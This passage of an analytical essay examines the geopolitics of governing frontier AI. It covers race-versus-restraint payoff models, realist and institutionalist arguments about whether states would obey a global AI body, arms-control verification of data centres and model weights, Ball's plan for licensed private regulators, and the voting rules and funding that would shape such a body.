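The example also treats p as fixed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) objects to treating AI as a roll of the dice with a set probability of disaster, because the risk depends on how people build and govern it. Suppose that a state racing alone has time to be careful and has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, but that the chance rises to 70% when two states race. Racing alone then gives 3.2, which is better than mutual restraint. But a state whose rival is already racing gets 0.8 by standing aside and only 0.6 by joining in. Each state wants the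 other to give way, as in a game of chicken. If AI development works this way, a single clear leader would be safer than a close race, though still riskier than mutual restraint.

### Could the reasons for racing be reasons not to race?

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended acquiring human-level AI through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that anyone who accepts the case for a race to superintelligence should also think the race self-defeating.

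That case assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, even over states with nuclear weapons, and that governments know this and act rationally to survive. But Katzke and Futerman argue that if both assumptions are true, a state that tries to win faces dangers at every stage.

A race between states to build powerful AI might start a war before the race is over. If an American system could disable China's nuclear deterrent, China would have good reason to attack the data centres before the system was finished. Some strategists hope that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone from trying to build such a system. China might not attack if it didn't understand the stakes, but then it would not be racing. The United States could try to keep the project secret, but it would probably be too big to hide. China might also hold back because it expected to win,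 but this would mean the race was close, with no time to spare for safety. Stealing the American system would let China erase the lead, but preventing theft would make force more tempting.

A state that avoided war could still lose control of the AI it built. Gradual progress would give rivals time to catch up or intervene, so a decisive military advantage probably requires a sudden jump in capability. A sudden jump also leaves the least time to work out how to control the system. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, but they argue that it is more likely if the racing states are right to expect such an advantage.

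Even if the United States won the race to build superintelligence and kept the system under control, it could lose the democracy the system was meant to defend. The few people in charge of a system that could defeat any foreign army would also have enormous power over their own country, which would make a coup much easier.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that superintelligence presents states with a trust dilemma. They illustrate this with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 1 for mutual racing, 2 for racing alone and 0 for holding back while the rival races. With those numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. They infer that verification, which is how parties to an agreement check on each other, could work even if it were far from perfect.

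This is too optimistic, as another of their own examples suggests. In it, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If Chinese domination would be as bad as losing control, the United States will go ahead. To stop it, verification would have to meet the demanding standard of bringing the chance of a Chinese project below 10%. Katzke and Futerman could reply that the 10% risk of building leaves out war and the end of democracy. But the leaders who decide whether to race may not be put off by a concentration of power if they expect to hold it.

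The argument also applies only to people who expect a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that a government can seek a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence.

### Does a clear lead buy time for safety?

Others agree that a close race is dangerous and conclude that democracies should secure a clear lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superintelligence would bring a military advantage comparable only to that of nuclear weapons. He thought a lead of a year or two, unlike one of a month or two, would let the United States devote some months to safety at the critical moment.

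Amodei proposed an "entente" of democracies in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. They would secure their supply chains, build powerful AI quickly and keep advanced chips away from their adversaries. They would use the resulting military superiority to put pressure on those adversaries, while offering a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported the coalition, until even its worst adversaries found it better to stop competing and accept the same deal.

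The race model supports part of this plan. When capabilities are public, the leader can maintain a safety level of Δ/e, so doubling the lead doubles the leader's safety until it reaches the maximum. Amodei made nearly the same point in September 2026. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports his view that the democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese projects.

But measures that widen the lead (Δ) may also increase enmity (e), which lowers the leader's safety in the formula. If export controls raised Δ from 0.2 to 0.3 but also raised e from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety would fall from 0.4 to 0.3. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how to measure enmity between the United States and China. China's response to Amodei's essay is some evidence of this effect, though Beijing already resented the controls.

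The United States seems to have room to slow down. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts American compute at ten times China's. Epoch AI's more recent figures suggest about seven times, which is still a large advantage. However, the leading American company, Anthropic, has another American company as its closest rival. Its record score on Epoch AI's index was only five points above OpenAI's, so the most immediate pressure to cut corners comes from inside the United States.

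Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes AI companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, like the two states in the earlier example. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI down if that became necessary. An American law could ease the competitive pressure among American companies without a treaty or a global body. Rivalry with China would then limit only how far the law could go.

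Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who also works on AI safety, rejects the strategy of having a coalition build powerful AI quickly. In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark (2024) calls it a "suicide race". He expects human-level AI to arrive before anyone knows how to control it, so unlike in an ordinary arms race, both sides would lose if either finished. He also argues that a coalition that built quickly would push China to do the same, and that both would cut corners on safety.

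He would rather have countries keep developing "tool AI", meaning systems that people can control and use for particular purposes, such as medical research. Each country would set its own safety standards and forbid more general systems until their developers could give numerical guarantees of safety, as makers of jet engines and nuclear reactors do. The United States and China would adopt these rules out of self-interest and could then press other countries to follow.

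In the two-state example, Tegmark believes that p is close to 1. If p were 90%, a state would need to see only about a 4% chance that its rival would hold back for waiting to be in its own interest. So his disagreement with Amodei is mainly about whether researchers can learn to control AI in time. They also disagree about which outcome is worse, since someone who fears permanent dictatorship as much as extinction will accept more risk to prevent dictatorship. Tegmark's plan depends on governments sharing his view of the danger. A government that thought control was nearly solved would see little benefit to itself in waiting.

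Even if control turns out to be feasible, a large lead could be dangerous. Bauschard cites a warning by FP Analytics, a research group, that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it believed that American companies were close to human-level AI. He also questions what counts as a lead, since China could be behind on the best models and ahead in robots or manufacturing. It is not obvious how a better model would produce military domination. If it wouldn't, there is less reason to race and less reason for China to attack.

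### Where Amodei and the US government stand in late 2026

In June 2026, according to a summary by Fudan University in Shanghai, Amodei wanted a coalition of the United States and its allies, with tighter controls on chip exports. Amadori, writing on the forum LessWrong, objected that everyone would still have to cut corners if such a coalition tried to stay ahead. By September Amodei was calling for a slowdown, though he still wanted the United States and its allies to keep the lead.

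Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no company had solved alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. He also asked governments to make international coordination a top priority (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*).

On 6 December Amodei wrote that the American AI industry should join a global pause that included China but should not pause unilaterally. AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reports that he thought a global pause was worth trying for, though its chances were "very low", and that it could give safety researchers at least an extra year or two. He said that a pause would have to be verifiable and doubted that it would last, according to Anadolu Ajansı's Turkish news report *Anthropic CEO'su Amodei, "Çin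 de dahil olursa" yapay zekada duraklamayı destekleyebileceğini belirtti*. He thought a global slowdown was more realistic, in which export controls and better security would hold China back and China would limit its own AI because it threatened the Communist Party.

A state in the two-state example would reason this way if it thought p was above 1/4 but had little trust in its rival. It would prefer that both states hold back but would refuse to do so first.

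Amodei also has a commercial interest in the outcome. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) points out that Anthropic was leading the race that Amodei, its chief executive, wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown could help preserve its lead. This is a good reason not to let Amodei set the pace himself, but he may still be right about the danger.

In September, by contrast, President Trump called fears of an AI catastrophe a "hoax" and said that restrictions on American companies would only help Chinese ones. TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"* (2026) also reports that China's Foreign Ministry dismissed such fears in the same week. The two governments set up a dialogue on AI that month, so they may be less dismissive in private. But if they mean what they say in public, both put p well below 1/4. In that case, even if inspectors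 convinced each government that the other was holding back, each would still be tempted to race.

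## Why do realists doubt that states would obey a global body?

If Washington and Beijing both decided that a race to superintelligence was too dangerous and set up a global body with the authority to forbid it, realists would expect them to obey it only until obeying harmed their interests. Structural realism, the version of the theory that the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz set out in 1979, explains rivalry by the position that states are in, with little regard to whether their leaders are wicked. No higher authority protects states, so even a government that only wants to survive has to prepare for attack.

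Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, derives this rivalry from five assumptions:

- no authority stands above states;
- every state has some ability to attack the others;
- no state can be certain what the others intend, and intentions can change;
- states want above all to survive;
- they think strategically about how to do so, though they sometimes miscalculate.

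Together, these assumptions give every state reason to fear the others, rely on itself and seek more power than its rivals have, though none of them leads to conflict on its own. Some realists dispute the last step and think states mostly want to keep the position they already hold.

Mearsheimer defines institutions as rules for how states should cooperate and compete, and points out that states must choose to obey the rules they made. The most powerful states shape those rules to keep or increase their power, which raises the separate question of whose interests a global AI body would serve. In his view, the balance of power kept the peace in Europe during the Cold War, and NATO was mainly a tool the United States used to manage that balance.

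Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, agree with realists that states are self-interested and that no higher authority can enforce agreements between them. But they think institutions still change what states do, and they ask why governments would spend so much on organisations that made no difference. Mearsheimer had predicted that NATO might fall apart after the Cold War and that the European Community would weaken. By 1995 the Community had become the European Union and taken in three new members, and NATO was considering enlargement. The political scientist John Ruggie added that American leaders had pursued institutional goals since the Second World War, in the United Nations, NATO and European unification, over the objections of realists.

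This is a good reply to the claim that institutions hardly matter. It is less helpful for AI, where a global body would have to keep a great power from doing something it might consider necessary for its survival.

### Unequal gains

An agreement can benefit both sides and still fail because one side benefits more. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, argued that states worry about such gaps because a partner could later use its larger gain against them. He expressed a state's view of an agreement as

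U = V − k(W − V)

where V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain and k is how much the state cares about the gap. If an agreement brings one state 10 and the other 6, its value to the second state is 6 − 4k. That state refuses once k exceeds 1.5, even though it gives up a gain of 6 by doing so.

This concern also makes restraint harder in the two-state example. If neither state cared about the gap, mutual restraint was stable when the risk of catastrophe, p, was above 25%. But if states do care about the gap, racing alone is worth (1 − p)(4 + 3k), because the racer gets a lead over its rival as well as a better result for itself. Mutual restraint is still worth 3, so it is stable only if the risk exceeds 45% when k is 0.5, or 57% when k is 1.

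Some evidence suggests that governments think this way even about allies. Mearsheimer cites a study by Michael Mastanduno, which found that worries about Japan's relative gains shaped American policy on fighter aircraft, satellites and high-definition television. American export controls on AI chips look similar, because they cost American companies sales in order to hold China back.

Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, found that Grieco's formula doesn't match his verbal claim that a state will refuse to cooperate if it expects its partner to gain more. Suppose a state would gain 25, its partner would gain 60 and k is 0.7. The formula gives 25 − 0.7 × (60 − 25) = 0.5, so the state should accept even though its partner would gain more.

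Lieshout's more important objection is that Grieco ignores what happens without an agreement. A state may accept an alliance that benefits its partner more if the alternative is destruction by a common enemy. Fear of an AI race likewise makes a state more willing to accept an unequal agreement. Suppose the race would leave each state worse off by 5. The state that gains 6 from an agreement should then compare 6 − 4k with −5, and it will accept as long as k is below 2.75.

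The same correction can also weaken the case for an agreement. If a state expects to gain 2 from the race and its rival to lose 2, refusing is worth 2 + 4k, and the state will accept the unequal agreement only if k is below 0.5. The United States may be in roughly this position, given its lead in compute.

A limit on AI would almost certainly affect the United States and China unequally. If the agreement let both countries build up to the current American level, China could erase the American lead. If it froze each country at its current level, China would have to accept staying behind. The two governments could therefore both want a limit and still fail to agree on which one.

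Keohane and Martin think institutions are especially useful here. When several agreements are possible, an institution can make one of them the obvious choice. It can also show each side what the other is gaining and help to even out the gains over time. If one state gains 10 and its partner gains 6, the first can pass 2 to the second. Both then have 8, and k no longer matters because there is no gap between them. This could work well for the commercial benefits of AI, but it would work badly for a military lead, because money is poor compensation for being vulnerable to a rival.

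They also argue that relative gains matter much less under some conditions. In Robert Powell's model, gaps matter less when an attacker would suffer heavy losses, and in Duncan Snidal's, they matter less when there are many states, since each can find allies against the rest. Mearsheimer replies that such conditions are uncommon. The superpowers competed intensely even though nuclear weapons made attacking one suicidal. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, a 1993 exchange with Powell and Snidal, Grieco objects that Snidal avoids the realist argument through his assumptions instead of answering it.

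The realist argument may hold for AI even if Snidal was right. He conceded that relative gains have important effects when there are only two actors, and two countries have about four-fifths of the world's AI compute.

### Who would punish a great power?

A global body would have no police, so it would depend on its members to punish cheating. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), the political scientist Robert Axelrod showed how cooperation might work without an enforcer. When two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or cheat, each can start by cooperating and then copy the other's last move, a strategy called tit-for-tat. A player who cheats gains in that round but faces retaliation in the next. Axelrod called the influence of later rounds on present choices the "shadow of the future".

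Suppose the two states in the earlier example choose between restraint and racing every year, and the risk of catastrophe is small enough to ignore. Mutual restraint is worth 3 a year to each state. A state that cheats gets 4 in the first year, but its rival then starts racing too, and both get 2 a year after that. If a state values each year nine-tenths as much as the year before, keeping the agreement is worth 30 in total, compared with 22 for cheating.

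If a year's head start gave the cheat a decisive strategic advantage, its rival could no longer retaliate, and the cheat would keep getting 4 every year. Cheating is the better choice if the chance of such an advantage is above 44%.

Mearsheimer makes the same point with a phrase from the political scientist Charles Lipson, "swift, decisive defection". If a partner cheats on a trade agreement, a country loses some money and can retaliate the next year, but if a rival cheats on an arms agreement, it might never get the chance. Axelrod's mechanism is therefore least reliable for superintelligence, if superintelligence would give a decisive advantage. If better AI brings only a gradual advantage, retaliation could work about as well as it does for other weapons. An institution could also help by detecting a secret project early enough for the other side to respond before the lead became decisive.

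Other countries could threaten sanctions, but the threat would not be very credible against the United States, whose leaders could foresee why others would hesitate to carry it out. Countries that imposed sanctions would hurt themselves and risk losing American chips, software and access to dollars, so each would prefer to leave it to the others. Sanctions also could not undo the completion of a forbidden system, and they would antagonise a state that had just become more powerful.

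The United Nations could not use sanctions to make the United States or China obey, because each can veto them in the Security Council. Removing the veto for nuclear violations was one of the disputed terms of the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal of 1946 for world control of nuclear technology.

Even a powerful state can be reluctant to confront a cheat. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank that is sceptical of arms control, complains that Washington often keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped, because it wants to protect the negotiating process. This account is one-sided, since the United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019 after years of accusing Russia of violating it. But leaving a treaty is a weak punishment, because it frees the violator from its limits too.

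Great powers have also left several other agreements. In 2023, Russia suspended its part in the transparency process of New START, a treaty limiting nuclear arsenals. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists the Open Skies Treaty and the Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty among those already abandoned by then. It also credits these treaties with making East-West competition more stable and predictable while they lasted. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty lasted about three decades. For AI, even a few years of restraint could be valuable if researchers used them to learn how to control the systems.

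The institutionalists' main evidence on economic sanctions comes from Lisa Martin, who found that countries cooperate much more on them when an international organisation is involved. During the Falklands War of 1982, Britain got its European partners to maintain sanctions on Argentina by making concessions on the European Community's budget and farm policy. Mearsheimer considers this an easy case, because no country's core interests were threatened and Britain could have made similar deals without the Community. Keohane and Martin reply that the sanctions caused intense conflict within some countries, and that American support came only after fighting broke out.

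They have the stronger argument here, but Argentina was not a great power. The case shows that an institution can help states punish a weaker country together, which gives little reason to think those states would punish the strongest one.

Two of their other examples are more promising for AI, because compliance did not depend on states punishing each other. Ronald Mitchell studied treaties against oil pollution at sea and found that compliance depended on the kind of rule. Rules on which tanks were allowed on ships greatly reduced deliberate oil dumping. In the other example, the European Court of Justice extended European law deep into the domestic law of member states, so governments that broke European law faced their own judges.

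An AI treaty could borrow from both. It could require the few companies that make advanced chips to build limits into them, and governments could write its terms into national law so that their courts would enforce them against AI companies. These measures might stop a private laboratory from cheating on its own, but they would do much less to stop a government that wanted to cheat, especially one that controlled its courts or ran the project in secret.

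### Inspectors who learn too much

Fear of cheating is only part of the reason arms control is rare. A state could prove that it was keeping an agreement by letting its rival inspect it, and both would save the cost of an arms race. But Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states often refuse because inspections would reveal too much else. An inspector who confirms that a base contains no forbidden missiles may also learn how to attack the base. An agreement needs enough transparency to expose cheating, but not so much that it endangers the inspected state.

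Their model shows how much transparency an agreement needs. A state that arms in secret pays a cost c and has a probability λ of succeeding in each period. If it fails, its rival still detects the attempt with probability τ. Success is worth G more to the state than being caught and punished. The most that the rival can offer it for keeping the agreement is S, the amount the two sides save by avoiding an arms race. Ignoring the small difference in value between one period and the next, the state keeps the agreement if

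[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − c

The left side is what the state can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

Suppose that λ is 10%, S is 15, G is 100 and c is 2. The rival then needs at least a 48% chance of detecting an attempt to deter it. If its satellites and spies can provide that, neither state has to admit inspectors. If they can't, the state must let inspectors in, and they might learn other secrets too. If G were 200 instead, even certain detection would not deter the state, because it might succeed before its rival could react. This is a serious problem for an agreement on superintelligence, which could be enormously valuable to a state that cheated successfully.

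Coe and Vaynman find the same difficulty in three arms races that together account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections, although it had nothing to hide, because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. This fear had some basis, since American intelligence did use the UN inspections to spy on the regime. But the obstruction looked like evidence of a weapons programme and contributed to the 2003 war.

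Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them to be sure that Germany remained weak. The most successful agreements limited only the largest warships, which spies could count without inspections. The Cold War superpowers also mostly limited weapons that each could monitor from outside. They accepted inspections in the rare cases where these would reveal little else.

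In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) studied 24 military technologies that also have civilian uses to find which make the problem worst. Inspectors need to see more when a military use looks like a civilian one, and they can do more damage when the technology is present throughout the economy and the armed forces.

| | Narrow range of uses | Used almost everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognise | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to an agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements possible with limited inspection |
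| Military use hard to recognise | Nuclear technology: agreements possible with intrusive inspection | Drones, cyber weapons and space weapons: almost no agreements |

By these criteria, AI belongs with the drones and cyber weapons. The same model can help a company repair its software or an army attack someone else's, and businesses and armed forces use AI for many purposes. This is a strong reason to doubt analogies with nuclear inspection. But AI has several parts that a treaty could control, and some are easier to inspect than others.

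Data centres are the easiest part of AI development to monitor, because the largest ones are too big and use too much electricity to hide well, and inspectors could count the chips inside. Counting chips would not show what a company was using them for, but a treaty could avoid this problem by limiting large training runs whatever their purpose. States would then give up some civilian benefits, and inspectors could still learn about secret military work or the building's defences. Monitoring devices that reported only the total amount of computation would reveal less, if both sides could trust that nobody had tampered with them.

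Model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, are much harder to inspect. They are small enough to copy onto portable drives, and anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. An inspector with full access could therefore steal the capability the treaty was meant to contain. Testing the model through a restricted interface would be safer for its owner. The owner could also publish a digital fingerprint of the weights, which would let inspectors confirm later that a data centre was running the model they had tested. Neither method would rule out a second model elsewhere.

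Military uses of AI are probably the hardest to verify. If an army showed its rival which model guided its drones, the rival could look for ways to fool the model, but an army that refused to show anything could hide a violation. A workable treaty might have to limit the training of the most capable systems and leave most military uses alone, but armed forces could still use whatever systems they already had.

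Keohane and Martin argue that realists should value institutions because they provide information. States that know little about a rival have to plan for the worst, and better information lets them relax. Coe and Vaynman's cases show that states can also fear revealing information. An international inspectorate might help by collecting sensitive data and telling members only whether a state had broken the rules. That is an advantage over inspection by rivals only if the inspected state believes that none of the inspectors work for its enemies.

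These obstacles also depend on domestic politics. According to New Books Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Jane Vaynman argues that leadership changes and social unrest can open the way to arms control between adversaries. A treaty that looks impossible today might therefore become possible when either side's leadership changes.

### Would governing AI everywhere mean watching everyone?

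Dean Ball, an American policy researcher, objects to global governance of AI because of the monitoring it would require. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues that each country has the right to decide how it uses AI, unless that use risks truly catastrophic harm. Ball sees no obvious way to enforce even that limit without global surveillance of all AI use. He supports diplomacy but doubts that a durable global regime is possible.

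Ball's objection is stronger against rules on how people use AI than against limits on building frontier systems, which for now require monitoring chips rather than people. He himself says that there are few frontier developers and that governments can monitor computing hardware much more easily than software.

But the monitoring might not stay that limited. Ball estimates that a given AI capability becomes about ten times cheaper each year. At that rate, a system that costs $1 billion to build today would cost $1 million in three years, and a body that wanted to keep controlling it would have to monitor far more people. He points to American chip controls as a warning. They began in 2022 as narrow restrictions on China, and by January 2025 the Biden administration had proposed rules for large computing clusters worldwide. A global body could avoid this expansion by letting older capabilities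 spread. That would be acceptable if defences had improved by then, but not if anyone with the capability could still cause a catastrophe.

Ball would rather have private organisations regulate frontier AI:

1. A government commission licenses several private regulators, which must be technically competent and independent of industry.
2. AI companies may choose one of them, which sets safety standards and audits the company every year.
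3. Certified companies get protection from lawsuits over harm that their customers cause by misusing AI. They lose it if they are reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
4. The commission can withdraw a negligent regulator's licence, which removes the protection from every company that the regulator certified.

Ball thinks competing regulators would learn faster than a government agency and find it easier to hire experts and adopt new technology. He also thinks they would be harder for any one interest group to control. He worries that AI companies could capture a central regulator, and that doctors, lawyers and other professionals could use it to protect themselves from competition. He expects private regulators to work across borders more easily than governments do, so a successful American system could spread without a treaty.

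Companies might choose the most lenient regulator. Similarly, before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to assess their products and could switch agencies if they disliked the rating. Ball's fourth rule is meant to prevent this, since a company that joins a lax regulator could lose its legal protection because of another company's mistake. But the rule could be hard to use if one regulator had certified most of the leading companies, because withdrawing its licence would expose all of them to lawsuits at once, including those that had done nothing wrong. The commission might hesitate for much the same reason that states hesitate to sanction a great power.

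Ball admits that the regulators would probably have to hire people from the AI industry, some of whom would have a financial interest in the companies they audited. He suggests making them sell their shares and limiting how many staff can come from industry. These precautions are sensible, but they depend on a government that wants strict regulation. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, argues that states often have reason to rely on powerful companies instead of constraining them, because the companies add to national power. A commission in Washington could face pressure to go easy on AI companies whenever strict standards seemed likely to help China.

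Legal protection is also a weak incentive when the possible harm is enormous. A company cannot pay for a global catastrophe, so the threat of lawsuits gives it little extra reason to prevent one. Ball suggests that the protection could end above some level of damage, such as $500 million, but withdrawing it after a catastrophe would be too late to prevent the harm.

His plan might well improve safety at American companies, and it would avoid many of the problems of international inspection. But it was designed for domestic use, and participation is voluntary. A secret military laboratory has little to fear from customers' lawsuits, so neither the American nor the Chinese government would have much reason to submit its projects to a private regulator.

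## Whose interests would a global AI body serve?

A great power that controlled a global body would have no need to disobey it. E. H. Carr, a British historian who had spent twenty years in the Foreign Office, made the classic case for suspecting that great powers would control such a body in *The Twenty Years' Crisis*. The victors of the First World War had founded the League of Nations to keep the peace, and it had plainly failed by the time he published the book in 1939.

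The League's supporters described peace, free trade and respect for treaties as interests everyone shared. Carr replied that these principles mainly suited countries that already had empires and favourable treaties. According to Wilson (2009), in *E.H. Carr's The Twenty Years' Crisis*, Carr thought the League's supporters had unconsciously mistaken a national interest for a universal one, not that they were lying. Nineteenth-century British statesmen, for example, saw that free trade made Britain richer and concluded that it did the same for the world. An essay on the website E-International Relations quotes Carr's view that pleas for world union come from "dominant nations which may hope to exercise control over a unified world".

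This is a reason to ask who benefits from a principle, but it does not show that the principle is wrong. A rule against invasion suits countries that are content with their borders, but it also protects countries that might be invaded. Carr's suspicion of the League's defenders led him to give Hitler the benefit of the doubt, and he recommended appeasing Germany in a book published as the war began.

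Carr hoped for a consultative League that would rely on persuasion and help states revise unfair treaties peacefully, as Yamanaka points out in *A Critical Appraisal of the Liberal Tradition in Inter-war International Relations*. He did not want to abolish the League, but he objected to it enforcing the existing order. His argument is therefore much stronger against an AI agency with the power to punish than against a forum where governments talk.

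Carr's question is easy to apply to three plans for governing AI that appeared within two weeks in July 2026. In Geneva, the UN opened its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, then proposed an American standards body, funded by AI companies, that would vet frontier models before they reached the American market. In Shanghai, President Xi Jinping unveiled a cooperation body for developing countries, which China would lead. Schoemaker, a researcher at the Graduate Institute in Geneva who describes these events, notes that China presented its plan as inclusive. Each plan would put its sponsor at the centre, including the UN, whose main asset is its claim to represent everyone.

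The United States, the most powerful state, fits Carr's theory less well. It has most of the world's compute, but in September 2025 it told the UN that it rejected centralised global governance of AI. The Elders and other people with little control over the technology are keener on such governance. Perhaps a state that can dominate without a global institution sees no reason to create one.

### Why states join institutions that harm them

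Gruber's *Ruling the World* implies that a global AI body could leave some states worse off even though they would join it voluntarily. Suppose three states each get 5 without any institution. Two of them can form a club that gives them 7 each but diverts trade and investment from the third, which then gets 2 if it stays out and 3 if it joins. The third state joins, even though it was better off before the club existed. It cannot improve the terms by threatening to leave, because the other two would do well without it.

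Gruber, an American political scientist, calls this "go-it-alone power". His examples are European monetary union and NAFTA, the North American trade agreement. After the United States and Canada agreed on free trade in 1988, Mexican exporters faced Canadian rivals with better access to the American market. Refusing to join NAFTA would not have restored Mexico's earlier position.

Some founders of an institution can therefore remove the status quo from the available options rather than just offer a deal, so their preferences count for more (Gruber, 2004, *Power politics and the institutionalization of international relations*). In an earlier version of this work, Gruber (2003) adds that loose rules help to co-opt the losers and make them less likely to challenge the institution later. Exemptions and flexible deadlines in an AI treaty might serve the same purpose. Rosecrance's review of the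 book, *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, credits Gruber with new insight into why states join but disputes his explanation of why institutions have become stronger and more numerous.

Something similar may already be happening in AI. Since December 2025, the United States has led Pax Silica, a coalition covering chips, compute and critical minerals. According to Schoemaker, membership depends on geopolitical alignment. A country that would prefer to buy chips from everyone without taking sides loses that option once the main suppliers have joined.

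A global AI body would probably give its founders an advantage over other states. Its most practical penalty would be to cut off a country's supply of chips, and the states that control that supply could threaten to do this while negotiating the rules. It would be hard to design a body that could enforce its rules on everyone without giving those states this advantage.

But Gruber measures losses against the world before the institution existed, and with AI that world may not last. Lieshout's objection to Grieco applies here too. If an unrestrained race would reduce the third state from 5 to 1, joining a club that gives it 3 would be a gain. So a critic who compares a global body with today's world and a supporter who compares it with the likely future can agree on what the body would do and still disagree on whether poorer countries should want it.

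### Who gets to set the agenda?

States can lose influence before anyone votes if others decide what the vote is about. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) examined seven international initiatives from outside the UN:

- the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and those of the G20 (both 2019);
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024);
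- a declaration by the Global Partnership on AI (2022);
- a G7 ministers' statement (2023);
- the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley (2023) and Seoul (2024).

Seven countries were party to all of them: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Of the UN's 193 members, 118 were party to none. These included 48 of the 54 African states and 44 of the 54 in the Asia-Pacific group, but none of the 29 in the group of Western states.

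The first of these numbers is less striking than it looks because one of the initiatives was a G7 statement, so only the G7's seven members could have been party to all of them. The figure of 118 is better evidence of exclusion, though it leaves out regional agreements, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions. The absent countries include nine of the top 60 AI nations, according to slides from the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI.

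Every UN member can now take part in the Global Dialogue, so the count is partly out of date. But taking part in a discussion gives a state little influence if a smaller group writes the rules elsewhere.

The absent countries might also have chosen different subjects. Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore who was the principal researcher for the UN advisory body, observes in *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) that many people in developing countries worry less about the misuse of AI than about being left behind. When India hosted a summit in the series that began at Bletchley, it emphasised how to share AI's benefits. An agency that dealt only with catastrophic risks could protect Indians and Americans equally well and still leave out what the Indian government cared about most.

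### Three ways to count votes

The voting rule would change who controls a global AI body. The table shows four countries' voting shares under three rules. The compute figures are Epoch AI's estimates for chips since 2022.

| | One state, one vote | Votes by population | Votes by compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.5% | 4% | 72% |
| China | 0.5% | 17% | 10% |
| India | 0.5% | 18% | Part of the remaining 18% |
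| Fiji | 0.5% | 0.01% | Almost nothing |

If each state has one vote, the 97 smallest can form a majority with less than 4% of the world's people. If votes depend on population, the seven largest countries can outvote the other 186. If votes depend on compute, the United States has a majority by itself.

A higher threshold would stop the United States from deciding everything alone. Suppose votes depend on compute and a proposal needs 85% of them to pass. The United States could still veto any proposal, but it would need allies to pass one. If all countries other than the United States and China voted as a bloc, China would have a tenth of the votes but no influence on the result. The United States and the bloc would have 90% of the votes, enough to pass a proposal without China, while the United States and China would have only 82% and would still need the bloc. If the other countries were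 divided, however, the United States and China would need only a few of them.

The International Monetary Fund requires 85% of the vote for its most important decisions. Votes depend mainly on each member's financial quota, which roughly reflects the size of its economy. The United States has about 16.5% of the votes, just enough to block those decisions alone. India has less than 3%, so it would need allies with more than 12% to do the same. Members raised the threshold from 80% to 85% in the 1970s as the American share fell towards 20%, which preserved the American veto.

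In 2010 the IMF's members agreed to shift votes towards emerging economies, but the change had to wait until the US Congress approved it in December 2015. By then China had founded its own development bank, the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. The bank's most important decisions need 75% of the votes, and China has about 26%, which gives it the same kind of veto it had objected to the United States having at the IMF.

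The UN Security Council protects powerful states more openly. It has five permanent members and ten elected ones. A resolution needs nine votes and fails if any permanent member votes against it. If we ignore abstentions, 848 combinations of members can pass a resolution. Each permanent member is essential to all 848, because any of them could have blocked the resolution. An elected member is essential only when it is one of exactly four elected members voting in favour, which is the case in 84 combinations. By this measure, a permanent member has about ten times as much power as an elected one.

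The five permanent members of the UN Security Council are also the five states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows to keep nuclear weapons. They can veto amendments to the UN Charter too, so no one can take away their vetoes without their consent.

Powerful states would probably demand similar terms from an AI body, and some proposals already include them. The philosopher William MacAskill's plan for an international AI project, for example, gives the United States the largest share of the votes. A body without such terms might be fairer, but the United States and China would have little reason to join it, and without those two countries it would cover less than a fifth of the world's compute.

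### Money, staff and access to the models

Members can also steer an institution through its budget. The World Health Organization relies on voluntary contributions for most of its money, and donors often specify how it should spend them. After the United States, its largest donor, announced in January 2025 that it would leave, the organisation cut its planned budget for the next two years by about a fifth. An AI agency that needed American money would have to consider the risk of losing it before criticising an American company.

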